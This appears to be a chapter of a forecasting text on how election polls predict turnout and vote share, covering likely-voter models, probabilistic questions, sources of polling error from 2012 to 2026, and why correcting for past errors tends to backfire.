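In the 2014 elections to the American House of Representatives, differences in turnout turned a Democratic lead among registered voters into a Republican lead among those who voted. For *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016), Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 2,424 registered voters before and after the elections. It then looked them up in a national voter file, which is compiled from public records and shows who voted in each election but not for whom. In September, 42 per cent favoured a Democrat and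 38 per cent a Republican, but 73 per cent of the Republican supporters went on to vote, compared with 61 per cent of the Democratic supporters. Among the people who would eventually vote, Republicans were already ahead in September, by 44 per cent to 41. Turnout moved the lead by seven points, while later changes of mind moved it by only about two.

The simplest way to predict turnout is to ask people whether they will vote. The table compares what Pew's respondents said in September with later records of whether they voted.

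| Will you vote? | Share of registered voters | Voted | Party ahead in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 70% | 77% | Democrats, by 2 points |
| Probably | 20% | 36% | Democrats, by 18 points |
| Probably not | 7% | 13% | Democrats, by 24 points |
| Definitely not | 2% | 15% | Republicans, by 64 points |

The answers separate voters from non-voters fairly well, but the group who said "definitely" was so large that it contained over 40 per cent of the non-voters. Counting only that group would have put Democrats two points ahead. A numerical scale had the same problem. Of the people who rated their chance of voting at 7 or 8 out of 10, only 34 per cent voted.

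### The Perry-Gallup index

Most pollsters therefore ask several questions. In the 1950s and 1960s, Paul Perry of Gallup developed a set that pollsters still use in various forms. Pew tested seven of these questions, which ask how much thought the respondent has given to the election, how closely she follows public affairs, how often she votes, whether she has ever voted in her district, whether she voted in the last presidential election, how likely she is to vote in this election, and how she rates her chance of voting on a ten-point scale.

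The pollster gives respondents a point for each answer typical of a voter, such as having given the election "quite a lot" of thought or rating their chance of voting at 9 or 10 out of 10. Respondents aged 20 or 21 get one extra point and those aged 18 or 19 get two, because they have had few opportunities to vote. Anyone who says they definitely won't vote scores zero. The pollster then estimates turnout from similar past elections and the apparent interest in this one, and counts the highest scorers as voters, up to that share of the sample.

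Pew set the cutoff at 60 per cent of its registered voters. Of these voters, 48 per cent scored 7 and 15 per cent scored 6. Pew therefore counted everyone who scored 7, gave each person who scored 6 a weight of 0.8 to make up the remaining 12 per cent, and ignored everyone else. But only 83 per cent of those who scored 7 voted, while people who scored 5 or less made up 22 per cent of all voters.

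The forecast also depended heavily on the cutoff, because people who scored 7 favoured Republicans and most who scored 5 or 6 favoured Democrats. A 60 per cent cutoff gave a tie, 50 per cent gave Republicans a three-point lead, and 45 per cent gave them a five-point lead. The 50 per cent cutoff matched the true lead among eventual voters, but 63 per cent of the sample voted, so a pollster would have got the lead right only by underestimating turnout.

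Predicting national turnout correctly would not have solved this, because people who answer political surveys are more likely to vote than other people. The right cutoff for a sample is therefore higher than the national turnout rate, and Pew says pollsters have no agreed way of working out how much higher.

### Weighting by probability, and recorded votes

Instead of applying a cutoff, a pollster can weight each respondent by her chance of voting. Delavande and Manski (2010), in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, quote the pollster Mark Mellman, who imagined a likely voter with an 80 per cent chance of voting and an unlikely one with a 20 per cent chance. Suppose a sample contains 100 of each. The likely voters favour A by 54 to 46, and the unlikely ones favour B by 60 to 40. Counting only the likely voters puts A eight points ahead. Weighting gives A 0.8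 × 54 + 0.2 × 40 = 51.2 votes and B 48.8, so A leads by only 2.4 points.

To estimate these chances, the pollster needs survey answers and turnout records from an earlier election. She can use these to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a set of answers into a probability between 0 and 1, and then apply it to the respondents in the new survey. This works like the conversion tables used for purchases and relies on the same assumption, that the old relationship between answers and behaviour still holds.

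Another option is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits a random part of the sample into groups whose members are increasingly alike in whether they voted. A random forest can detect predictive combinations of answers that a simple regression misses, but it can also fit patterns that are due to chance.

Pollsters can also use voter files, which record whether people voted in past elections. In Pew's sample, 84 per cent of the people with a record of voting in the 2010 midterm election voted in 2014, compared with 36 per cent of those without one. Pollsters can add these records to a regression or a random forest, or buy a ready-made turnout score from a specialist company. Many campaign pollsters draw their samples from voter files, so they have the records from the start. A pollster who dials random numbers has to ask for a name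 and address to find the right record, and many people refuse to give them. The files also under-represent people who have moved often or have low incomes.

Pew compared 16 versions of these methods. The target was a three-point Republican lead, the result the September survey would have shown if it had included only people who went on to vote. In the table, R+2 means a two-point Republican lead and D+2 a two-point Democratic one.

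| Method | Seven questions only | With demographics and political views | With recorded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry-Gallup index, cutoff | tie | – | R+1 |
| Logistic regression, cutoff | D+2 | R+2 | R+2 |
| Logistic regression, weights | D+2 | R+2 | tie |
| Random forest, cutoff | R+1 | R+7 | R+6 |
| Random forest, weights | R+1 | R+6 | R+3 |
| Commercial turnout score, weights | – | – | R+4 |

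Adding recorded votes to the seven questions moved every forecast towards the Republicans, which usually made it more accurate. Choosing between a cutoff and weights generally mattered less than choosing what information to include.

The comparison was unfair to the Perry-Gallup index, however, because Pew fitted the regressions and random forests to turnout in 2014 and then used them to "forecast" the same election, whereas the index uses a fixed scoring rule. The random forest's exact forecast is also less impressive because the same method with a cutoff missed by three points. The comparison also covered only one election, in which turnout was unusually low, at 36 per cent of eligible adults.

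### Errors that cancel out

Stated intentions can predict total turnout correctly while being wrong about many individuals. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, checked 29,403 interviews from three elections against turnout records. Before the 2008 presidential election, 9,272 of 11,025 respondents (84.1 per cent) said they were almost certain to vote. According to the records, 84.1 per cent of the sample voted.

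About 1,230 of the people who said they were almost certain to vote didn't, and about 1,230 of the others did. Of the 201 people who said they would not vote, 55 per cent voted. If a forecaster counts "almost certain" as 100 per cent and every other answer as zero, her signed bias is zero, but her Brier score is 0.22, which is worse than the 0.13 she would get by giving everyone the base rate of 84.1 per cent.

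Rogers and Aida suggest several reasons why people who say they won't vote often do. Some may say this to end the call or show their disgust with politics. Others may not expect a campaign, friends or family to persuade them later, or may misjudge what they will do.

These errors don't always cancel out. Before New Jersey's 2009 election, callers surveyed Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in the 2006 midterm, and told them the call was meant to encourage them to vote. Of these respondents, 66 per cent said they planned to vote but only 42 per cent did, so the survey overstated their turnout by about 25 points. The choice of respondents and the stated purpose of the call probably both made false promises more common.

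A forecast can get total turnout right and still get the mix of voters wrong. Rogers and Aida found that people who said they would vote were demographically similar to those who said they wouldn't. Actual voters, however, were older than non-voters and more likely to be white and to belong to a party. Young, Black and non-partisan respondents were more likely to say they would vote and then not do so. If these groups favour one candidate, relying on stated intentions will overstate that candidate's support.

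Past voting predicted turnout better than stated intentions did in all three elections. The table shows how much of the variation in turnout each explained, in models that also included age and gender.

| Election | Stated intention | Past voting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2008 | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Wisconsin recall, 2011 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

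When people's stated intentions conflicted with their voting history, their history was often the better predictor. In 2008, 76 per cent of those who said they would not vote but had voted in both previous general elections did vote. Of those who said they were almost certain to vote but had voted in neither, 65 per cent did.

One possible reason is that people don't think about their past voting when they predict whether they will vote. Rogers and Aida tested this in Wisconsin by asking a random half of the respondents whether they had voted in a recent election before asking about the next one. About 80 per cent of the predictions were correct in both groups.

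An interviewer may notice signs of whether someone will vote that are lost if only the answer is recorded. Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports two studies in which callers guessed which of the people who said they would vote would actually do so. In the first, people the callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely. The second suggested that the callers were picking up non-verbal signs of uncertainty and deception.

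### Asking voters for probabilities

A percent-chance question lets voters express that uncertainty themselves. Delavande and Manski tested such questions in seven rounds of interviews, about two weeks apart, from 4 August 2008 until just before the presidential election on 4 November. They used the American Life Panel, a group that the research organisation RAND surveys repeatedly over the internet.

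Respondents first read a short explanation of percentages. They then answered, "What is the percent chance that you will vote in this year's presidential election?" Next, they gave the chance that they would vote for Barack Obama, John McCain or someone else, "If you do vote". Multiplying the two answers gives a person's overall chance of voting for each candidate. Respondents also answered ordinary verbal questions in each round, and after the election they reported whether they had voted and for whom.

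The table shows the turnout answers from mid-September.

| Verbal answer | Share of sample | Average stated chance | Middle half of stated chances | Said afterwards that they voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 82% | 99% | all 100% | 99% |
| Probably | 10% | 73% | 50–90% | 75% |
| Probably not | 3% | 23% | 10–40% | 23% |
| Definitely not | 5% | 3% | all 0% | 5% |

The stated chances were close to the reported turnout in every group. People who gave the same verbal answer also differed in the chances they stated, because "probably" could mean anything from an even chance to near certainty.

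The answers about candidates were informative too, although people tended to be too cautious. All 28 or so voters who had put their chance of voting for Obama at 70 to 79 per cent did vote for him, but only 9 per cent of those who had put it at 11 to 20 per cent did. People who said 50 per cent split almost evenly, so in this case they seem to have meant even odds.

Delavande and Manski then used data from 1,020 people to test how well each kind of answer predicted whether a voter would choose Obama. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores. About half of the voters chose Obama, so predicting the base rate for everyone would score 0.25.

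| Answers used | Early August | Mid-September | Late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal only | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Probabilities only | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Both | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.018 |

Adding probabilities to the verbal answers cut the score by about 15 per cent in August but only 6 per cent in late October. Probabilities alone did better than verbal answers in August and worse in October. Delavande and Manski hadn't expected this, but it makes sense because fewer voters are undecided near the end of a campaign. The gains may be slightly exaggerated, since Delavande and Manski fitted the formulas to the same people whose votes they were predicting.

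Interviewing the same people repeatedly also helped. Adding the August answers to the September ones lowered the score from 0.042 to 0.036. In all seven rounds, 867 people gave their chance of choosing Obama. Leaving aside those who always said exactly 50 per cent, 362 never went below 50 and 419 never went above it. Nearly all the voters in these two groups voted as expected. The other 86 people mostly moved back and forth across 50 per cent. One of them put the chance of choosing Obama at 0, 25, 50, 0, 100, 100 and 100 per cent. The two consistent groups were so close in size that the waverers would have decided an election held among the panel, and 59 per cent of the waverers who voted chose Obama.

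The study's main weakness is that it relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted. Of the wider group of 1,814 panel members who answered the post-election survey, 90 per cent said they had voted, although national turnout was about 62 per cent. Delavande and Manski think this was mostly because the panel contained too many people from groups with high turnout, but in an earlier draft they acknowledged that they couldn't rule out some false reports.

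In 2014, 75 per cent of the registered voters in Pew's data said they had voted, but the records confirmed votes for only 63 per cent. Among people with no record of voting in 2012, 49 per cent said they had voted in 2014, but the records confirmed votes for only 21 per cent. Some of those whose claims were unconfirmed may have been missing from the files, but if most were misreporting, self-reports are least reliable for the irregular voters whose turnout is hardest to predict.

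Rogers and Aida's records from the same 2008 election provide a rough check on the panel's reports. Of the people who said they would "probably" vote, 74 per cent did, compared with 75 per cent in the panel. Of those who were "almost certain", 87 per cent voted, compared with 99 per cent of the panel's "definitely" group. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison can't show how many panel members gave false reports. But it does suggest that "probably" can be a reasonable guide to turnout in a presidential election, although only 36 per cent of the people who gave that answer voted in the midterm Pew studied.

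Because every respondent answered both kinds of question, the study can't show what a pollster would gain by switching from one to the other. Walsh and colleagues had tested this in the last two weeks before the 2004 presidential election. They asked a random half of an internet sample the usual questions and asked the other half for probabilities from 0 to 100. The table compares the results, excluding people who gave themselves no chance of voting or said they wouldn't vote.

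| | Bush | Kerry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual questions, 1,181 people | 48.1% | 49.2% | 2.7% |
| Probability questions, 1,190 people | 46.7% | 50.7% | 2.7% |
| Election result | 50.7% | 48.3% | 1.0% |

Both versions put the wrong candidate ahead, and the difference between them was well within sampling error (p = 0.55). The answers also implied almost the same turnout in each half of the sample, about 85 per cent, as Walsh and colleagues report in their appendix.

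The experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than about five points. More than three quarters of the people asked for probabilities were virtually certain that they would vote, and a similar share were certain of their candidate, so the new questions had little uncertainty to measure. This fits the 2008 finding that probabilities are most useful early in a campaign. Neither study shows that asking for probabilities makes a final poll much better at predicting the result.

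### The 2026 midterm

Some likely-voter models, which pollsters use to predict who will vote, seem to have made polls of the 2026 midterm elections less accurate. In the last three weeks of the campaign, polls that asked which party people would support for the House had Democrats ahead by about 9 points on average. Their projected lead in the vote, with some ballots still to be counted, was about 14 points. Polls of individual races also mostly underestimated Democrats. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, G. Elliott Morris (2026) mainly blames likely-voter models for the errors.

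The final survey for Morris's newsletter put Democrats 12 points ahead. But in his September and October surveys, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, closer to the projected margin of 14. In his reading of the public polls, the models that relied most on past voting appear to have had the largest errors.

People who did not vote in 2024 but did in 2026 help to explain how this could happen. They backed Democrats by 71 per cent to 25, according to The Voter Poll, a survey of the 2026 electorate. If they made up 10 per cent of voters but a model based on past voting expected only 5 per cent, that error alone would cut a 14-point Democratic lead to about 12 in the forecast. Voting records improved most of Pew's forecasts in 2014 because the regular voters in its sample leaned Republican and turned out as usual. But using these records can make forecasts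 less accurate when an election attracts people who usually stay at home.

The rival explanation is non-response bias. Democrats, or people moving towards them, may have been less likely to answer surveys than other people of the same age, education and party. In that case, even a perfect turnout model would have underestimated the Democratic lead.

Morris looked for signs of this in his own data. He had weighted his sample so that all adults' recalled votes matched the 2024 result, in which Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by 1.5 points. Among those who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won by 5.2 points, close to her lead of about 5 points among actual voters in The Voter Poll. This match is evidence that the "definitely" group had about the right political mix, because the weighting did not guarantee it.

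That comparison would not reveal a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats, because switchers still count as Trump voters. Morris therefore also checked the share who had switched. In his final poll, 9 per cent of the Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats, compared with 7 per cent in The Voter Poll. This makes a shortage of switchers less likely, but the difference is within the margin of error, and The Voter Poll is itself a survey that some people will have declined to answer.

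Morris was also analysing his own poll, which had come closer to the result than the average. Even if his sample was sound, other pollsters may have sampled too few Democrats, so non-response could still explain part of their larger miss. Because he compared the groups after the election, he already knew what result a good method should give.

Morris's simplest rule, counting only people who say they will definitely vote, would have done badly in 2014. In Pew's survey that year, this group favoured Democrats by two points, while the people who went on to vote favoured Republicans by three. The close match in 2026 may also be partly due to errors that cancelled out, as they did in Rogers and Aida's 2008 surveys. To find out, a pollster would have to check turnout records, as Pew did, to see which of the 2026 respondents voted.

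## How far election polls miss, and why past errors do not correct future ones

Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, all but three of about 43 national polls put George W. Bush ahead, but Al Gore narrowly won the popular vote. Walsh and colleagues calculated that unbiased random samples would almost never favour the same candidate so consistently in a tied race. The pollsters had probably made similar mistakes, and interviewing more people in the same way would not have corrected them.

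### Sampling error and shared error

The margin of error published with a poll covers sampling error, which comes from the luck of who ends up in the sample. For a candidate with a share p among n respondents, it is

Margin of error = ±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A poll of 800 respondents in an even race has a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of random samples of that size would fall within that distance of the truth, provided that the people who refuse to answer are like those who agree, and that the pollster knows who will vote.

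This margin applies to one candidate's share. If a poll puts one of two candidates a point too high, it puts the other a point too low, so the lead is wrong by two points. Some of the studies below measure errors in shares and others measure errors in leads, which are about twice as large.

Shared error is the part that all the polls of a race have in common, perhaps because they all reach too few people of a certain kind or all misjudge turnout. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

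Mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance measures how widely the polls scatter around their own average, and bias is the gap between that average and the result. Averaging k polls of the same size divides the sampling variance by k but leaves the bias as it was:

Typical error of the average = √(variance / k + bias²)

Suppose a candidate will win 51 per cent of the vote, and every poll interviews 800 people and tends to overstate her share by two points.

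| Polls averaged | Sampling error | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Twenty polls contain 16,000 interviews, so the formula gives their average a margin of error of only ±0.8 points. A forecaster who relied on this margin would wrongly expect the candidate to win between 52.2 and 53.8 per cent of the vote. Another eighty polls would narrow that range but hardly improve the forecast's accuracy.

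Polls of the 2026 Texas Senate race also missed by more than sampling error usually explains. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) lists final polls that had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead by 7.1 points (New York Times/Siena), 5.9 points (AtlasIntel) and 4 points (YouGov). He won by 12.1. The three polls had about 5,000 respondents in total, so sampling error should usually have left their average lead within 2.8 points of the result, but it was 6.4 points too low.

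### How large the errors have been

Comparing many polls with election results can show whether misses come from chance or bias, which a single poll can't. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error (root mean square) was about 3.5 points on a candidate's share, or 7 points on the lead, which is about twice what the stated margins of error implied.

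| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a candidate's share | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Expected from random sampling | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average size of the shared error | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Results inside the 95% margin of error | 73% | 74% | 88% |

A statistical model estimated the shared error by giving each race its own bias and its own amount of extra scatter. In a check on simulated polls with no bias, the model estimated a bias of only about 0.2 points, so the method itself can explain only a little of the 2 points it estimated in real Senate races.

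Late changes of mind don't seem to explain much of the error either, because polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules for predicting who will vote. Errors in different races in the same state also tended to run in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.50 between the biases of a state's presidential and Senate polls. A forecaster who expects a party to win five close races can therefore easily get all five wrong.

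In a discussion under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed that doubling every published margin of error would be a poor general rule, because bias doesn't shrink as samples grow. A poll of 10,000 people has a margin of about ±1 point. Doubling it gives ±2, which is no more than the average shared error in a Senate race. A small, carefully drawn sample may well be more accurate than a huge one made up of volunteers.

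Polls have not become less accurate over the long run, despite frequent claims that they have. Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. For the 220 elections with polls in the final week, they compared the average of those polls with each party's share of the vote. The mean error was 2.1 points from the 1940s through the 1970s and 2.0 since 2000. In eleven countries with regular polling since 1977, errors fell.

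This is surprising, because far fewer people now answer surveys. In the United States, response rates fell from 36 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2012. Jennings and Wlezien infer that pollsters have adapted, notably by weighting their samples to match the population. They had little information about individual pollsters' methods, so they couldn't measure how much weighting helped.

The errors they measured are mostly shared across pollsters. In the 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes, random sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. *A Moving Target* analyses 794 polls from Britain's 21 post-war general elections and an updated version of the international data. It also attributes a substantial part of the variation in error to differences between elections, some of which are harder to poll than others whoever does the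 polling.

Polls with errors of this size are still useful. Walsh and colleagues compared state presidential polls from 2000 to 2008 with a simple forecast that each state would vote for the same party as last time. In the final two weeks, 19 per cent of the polls had the wrong winner. The simple forecast was wrong 28 per cent of the time when states are weighted by how often pollsters surveyed them. Its error rate falls to about 20 per cent when each state counts once, because it does well in safe states, which pollsters rarely survey.

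### Swings in who answers

Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) show in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that the error polls share can change within days, which can distort measured changes in opinion. If the error stayed constant during the campaign, it would matter less for tracking those changes, because a two-point bias in both September and October would cancel out.

In mid-September 2012, a Pew survey had Barack Obama ahead of Mitt Romney by 51 per cent to 42. After Obama's poor performance in the first debate, on 3 October, Pew found a tie at 46 per cent. Commentators concluded that Romney had won over many voters, but the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 had also dropped, from 47 to 42 per cent, while the share who recalled voting for John McCain had risen from 32 to 37. Since nobody's 2008 vote could have changed, either the debate had altered people's memories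 or different people were answering the survey.

Separate samples can't show which of these happened, so Gelman and colleagues used a panel of people who took repeated surveys on the Xbox games console and had given their party, political views and 2008 vote when they joined. The analysis covered 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate. The group was highly unrepresentative, at 93 per cent male and mostly under 30, but large enough to include more than 5,000 women.

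The researchers divided the electorate into thousands of groups by sex, race, age, education and state, estimated Obama's support in each, and weighted the groups by their share of the 2008 electorate. After this adjustment, his support still fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as in ordinary polls. When they also adjusted for party, political views and 2008 vote, it fell by only two to three points. More than half of the apparent swing came from Democrats who had stopped answering. In the panel, 0.5 per cent moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2 per cent from Romney to Obama.

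The American Life Panel, which Delavande and Manski had used in 2008, provides a separate check. It paid its members for each interview and about 80 per cent of them responded, so the mix of people answering could change less. Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51 per cent in the panel, while it fell from 55 to 48 per cent in Pew's surveys.

Someone who won't take a survey after a bad debate may also be less likely to vote, in which case the drop would have reflected a real change in who was likely to vote. The researchers couldn't test this directly, but Democrats had returned to their old response rate by the third debate, nearly three weeks later. A forecaster who read the October polls as a lasting shift to Romney would have been wrong.

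### The direction of American errors, 2012 to 2026

Forecasters can correct a bias only if they know its direction in advance. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that errors across the 608 elections they studied were centred near zero, so polls had no lasting lean towards either party. They note that pollsters have strong reasons to notice and remove such a lean.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has reviewed the polling for each presidential election since 2016. Most of the table comes from its latest review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figure is an average of errors published by Pew Research Center (2026). A plus sign means polls overstated the Democrats' lead.

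| Election | Contests covered | Average error in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | President, state polls | −1.9 |
| 2016 | All offices | +3.1 |
| 2018 | All offices | +0.1 |
| 2020 | All offices | +4.6 |
| 2022 | All offices | −0.6 |
| 2024 | All offices | +2.7 |
| 2026 | 27 races for senator and governor | −4.2 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable, because every poll counts equally in AAPOR's figures while every race counts equally in the 2026 figure. But this difference can't explain why the direction changes.

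Polls overstated support for Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, which has seldom happened to either party since the 1930s, but the reasons seem to have differed. In 2016 the national polls were close to the result, and the serious errors were in a few key states, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022). *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the unusually large bias in 2016 to the high number of undecided voters. Many polls had also failed to weight by education. AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* reports that pollsters widely adopted such weights afterwards.

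The error in 2020 was nevertheless larger. The final averages had Joe Biden's national share almost exactly right but put Donald Trump's about three points too low, according to Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* (2024). AAPOR suggested that Trump's attacks on "fake" polls might have led his strongest supporters to refuse surveys. This is plausible but hard to test because pollsters can't question people who refuse to take part.

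Pollsters did better in 2024. In the last two weeks of the campaign, 611 poll results for all offices missed the margin between the candidates by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020, and state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944. But most of the error still favoured the Democrats. Pasek and colleagues found that polls had reached too few Republicans in Republican areas, overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters, and underestimated how many 2020 non-voters would vote.

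In 2026 the polling errors reversed direction but were similar in size to those in the state presidential polls of 2020. Polls understated the Democratic lead by at least two points in 21 of the 27 races that Pew Research Center examined, and by about four points on average. They understated it by 4.7 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives and by 8.9 points in both the Texas and Georgia Senate races. They overstated the Democrat's lead only in the Pennsylvania governor's race, by 2.2 points.

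Pew thought it far too early to identify the cause, although Morris had already blamed likely-voter models. Similar misses can have different causes, as shown by two August 2026 primaries described in the Washington Examiner's *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries* (2026). In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, the last Marquette Law School poll gave Francesca Hong 38 per cent and David Crowley 7, with 34 per cent undecided. Hong received 39 per cent, but Crowley received slightly more than that. His support had consolidated after the interviews ended, so the poll may have been right when Marquette took it.

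Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate primary by about one point after polls had shown him more than ten points ahead. Adam Carlson, who had polled the race, reweighted his sample to favour El-Sayed's opponent, Haley Stevens, as much as possible, but El-Sayed still led by double digits. Carlson concluded that the rural voters without degrees who took his survey held different views from those who didn't take it. Polling closer to election day might have caught Crowley's rise, but it would not have brought those missing voters into the Michigan sample.

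### Carrying the last error forward

Armstrong and colleagues could improve a car sales forecast by subtracting the previous year's bias. Polls overstated Democratic leads by 2.7 points in 2024, so a forecaster in 2026 might have tried the same correction and subtracted 2.7 points from every Democratic lead.

This would have made the forecast worse in 26 of Pew's 27 races and better only in Pennsylvania. The average error would have grown from −4.2 to −6.9 points. For the House vote, where polls showed a Democratic lead of about 9 points, the error would have grown from 4.7 to 7.4 points.

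The correction would also have changed some of the predicted winners. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the final averages had Democrats ahead by 2.6 points in the Texas Senate race and 0.3 in the Georgia governor's race, and showed a tie in the Iowa Senate race. The correction would have put Republicans ahead in all three, but Democrats won them all.

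One bad year doesn't prove the method is bad, so the next table shows the same test for each election since 2018. Every test subtracts the error of the election two years earlier.

| Election | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| 2026 | −4.2 | −6.9 |
| Average size | 2.4 | 4.6 |

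The correction nearly doubles the average error, and the one time it helped, it helped by a tenth of a point.

Midterms and presidential elections attract different voters, so it may be fairer to correct each election's polls using the error from the previous election of the same type. AAPOR's figures for state presidential polls make this possible for every election from 2004 to 2024. Subtracting the error from four years earlier leaves the average size of the error unchanged at 2.2 points. The correction would have reduced the error in 2020 and 2024, when the polls repeated an earlier mistake, but increased it in the four elections before that. In 2016, for example, correcting for the polls' understatement of Democrats in 2012 would have increased the error from 3.3 points to 5.2. For midterms, correcting for the small error of 2022 would have reduced the 2026 error only from 4.2 points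 to 3.6.

A little algebra shows how persistent errors must be for the correction to pay. Suppose they average zero in the long run and are typically the same size in every election, and let r be the correlation between one election's error and the next. Then

Mean squared error with correction = 2 × (1 − r) × mean squared error without it

Subtracting the last election's polling error from the current forecast helps only if r, the correlation between successive errors, is above 0.5. If successive errors are unrelated, the correction doubles the mean squared error and makes the typical error 41 per cent larger, because the forecast then contains both errors. A more cautious correction would subtract only the fraction r of the last error, which for 2026 would have been half a point with r at 0.2. But nobody can estimate r well from half a dozen elections, especially because pollsters change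 their methods after each bad miss.

Choosing pollsters by their latest results can unintentionally repeat the mistake of correcting for past errors. Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but Pasek and colleagues found no such advantage in 2022. These firms may simply tend to publish figures that favour Republicans, which would make them more accurate when other polls lean towards the Democrats. Pollsters also do not all miss in the same direction. In Stevenson's comparison of six close Senate races in 2026, AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat's lead in four and badly understated it in Texas.

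Past errors are more useful for setting the width of a forecast's range. The five average errors from 2016 to 2024 have a typical size of 2.8 points. Doubling that gives a range of about ±5.5 points around a lead, even when sampling error is negligible. For the 9-point Democratic lead in the 2026 House polls, the range is 3.5 to 14.5 points, which just includes the actual lead of a little under 14. Five elections are few to base any range on, and polls in a single state can miss by much more than the national average.

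### Weighting on recalled past vote

Pollsters have a better argument for correcting the sample itself. They can ask respondents how they voted in the last election and weight the answers so that the recalled votes match the actual result. Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, this adjusts to each survey by giving less weight to Democrats or Republicans, whichever group is overrepresented.

Suppose the last election was a tie, and 95 per cent of each party's voters will support it again while the rest switch to the other party. Democrats are more willing to take surveys, so 55 per cent of the sample recall voting Democratic and 45 per cent Republican. Without weights, the poll gives Democrats 0.55 × 95 + 0.45 × 5 = 54.5 per cent, a lead of nine points. Weighting the two groups of past voters equally gives a tie, which is correct if the same people vote again.

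But the likely voters in a sample could also divide 55 to 45 because many Republicans have decided to stay at home. Democrats will then win by nine points, and weighting the likely voters back to the old result removes a real lead. The pollster sees the same answers in both cases. She can try to avoid the mistake by weighting all adults, including those who didn't vote last time, before she estimates turnout, but her forecast then depends on the turnout model.

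Pasek and colleagues estimate that an ideal use of past votes could have cut the average polling error considerably in 2024, because most people voted as they had in 2020. Pollsters didn't get the full benefit, since they also had to know who would turn out and how far opinion had shifted. In 2026, Democratic supporters were more likely than Republican supporters to take surveys, so pollsters had good reason to give Democratic supporters less weight. But Pew similarly asks whether the weighting and turnout models allowed the electorate to differ enough from that of 2024.

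Weighting by past vote can also go wrong because people misremember how they voted. If some people who backed the loser now say they backed the winner, the sample seems to contain too many of the winner's supporters, and weighting will shrink a group that was the right size. A panel that records each vote soon after the election largely avoids this, but most polls interview new people each time and have to rely on their memories.

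Weighting to the same past result also makes polls more alike. In 2024 the swing-state polls agreed so closely that some observers suspected firms of adjusting their figures to match their competitors'. Pasek and colleagues found no evidence of that, and thought that wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting had probably reduced the spread. In the discussion under *Survey Statistics*, researchers who studied 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022 describe a similar trend towards smaller but more uniform errors. If errors are more uniform, averaging removes less of them, and close agreement between polls is weaker evidence that they are right.

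## Asking people about others instead of themselves

Polls and purchase surveys usually ask respondents about themselves. A forecaster can instead ask what other people will do. This may avoid the flattering answers people give about themselves and bring in information about people who never took the survey.

### The daffodil study

People typically think they are more likely than others to act generously, which can't be true of most of them. They may be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. To test which, *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) compared people's predictions about themselves and about others with what people did. In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming American Cancer Society charity drive, and how many of their peers would. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the results, along with those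 of two companion studies, one on voting and one on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

| Behaviour | Said they would | Expected of peers | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote for president | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

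The students' predictions about themselves were 23 to 40 percentage points too high, while their predictions about others were only 3 to 13 points too high.

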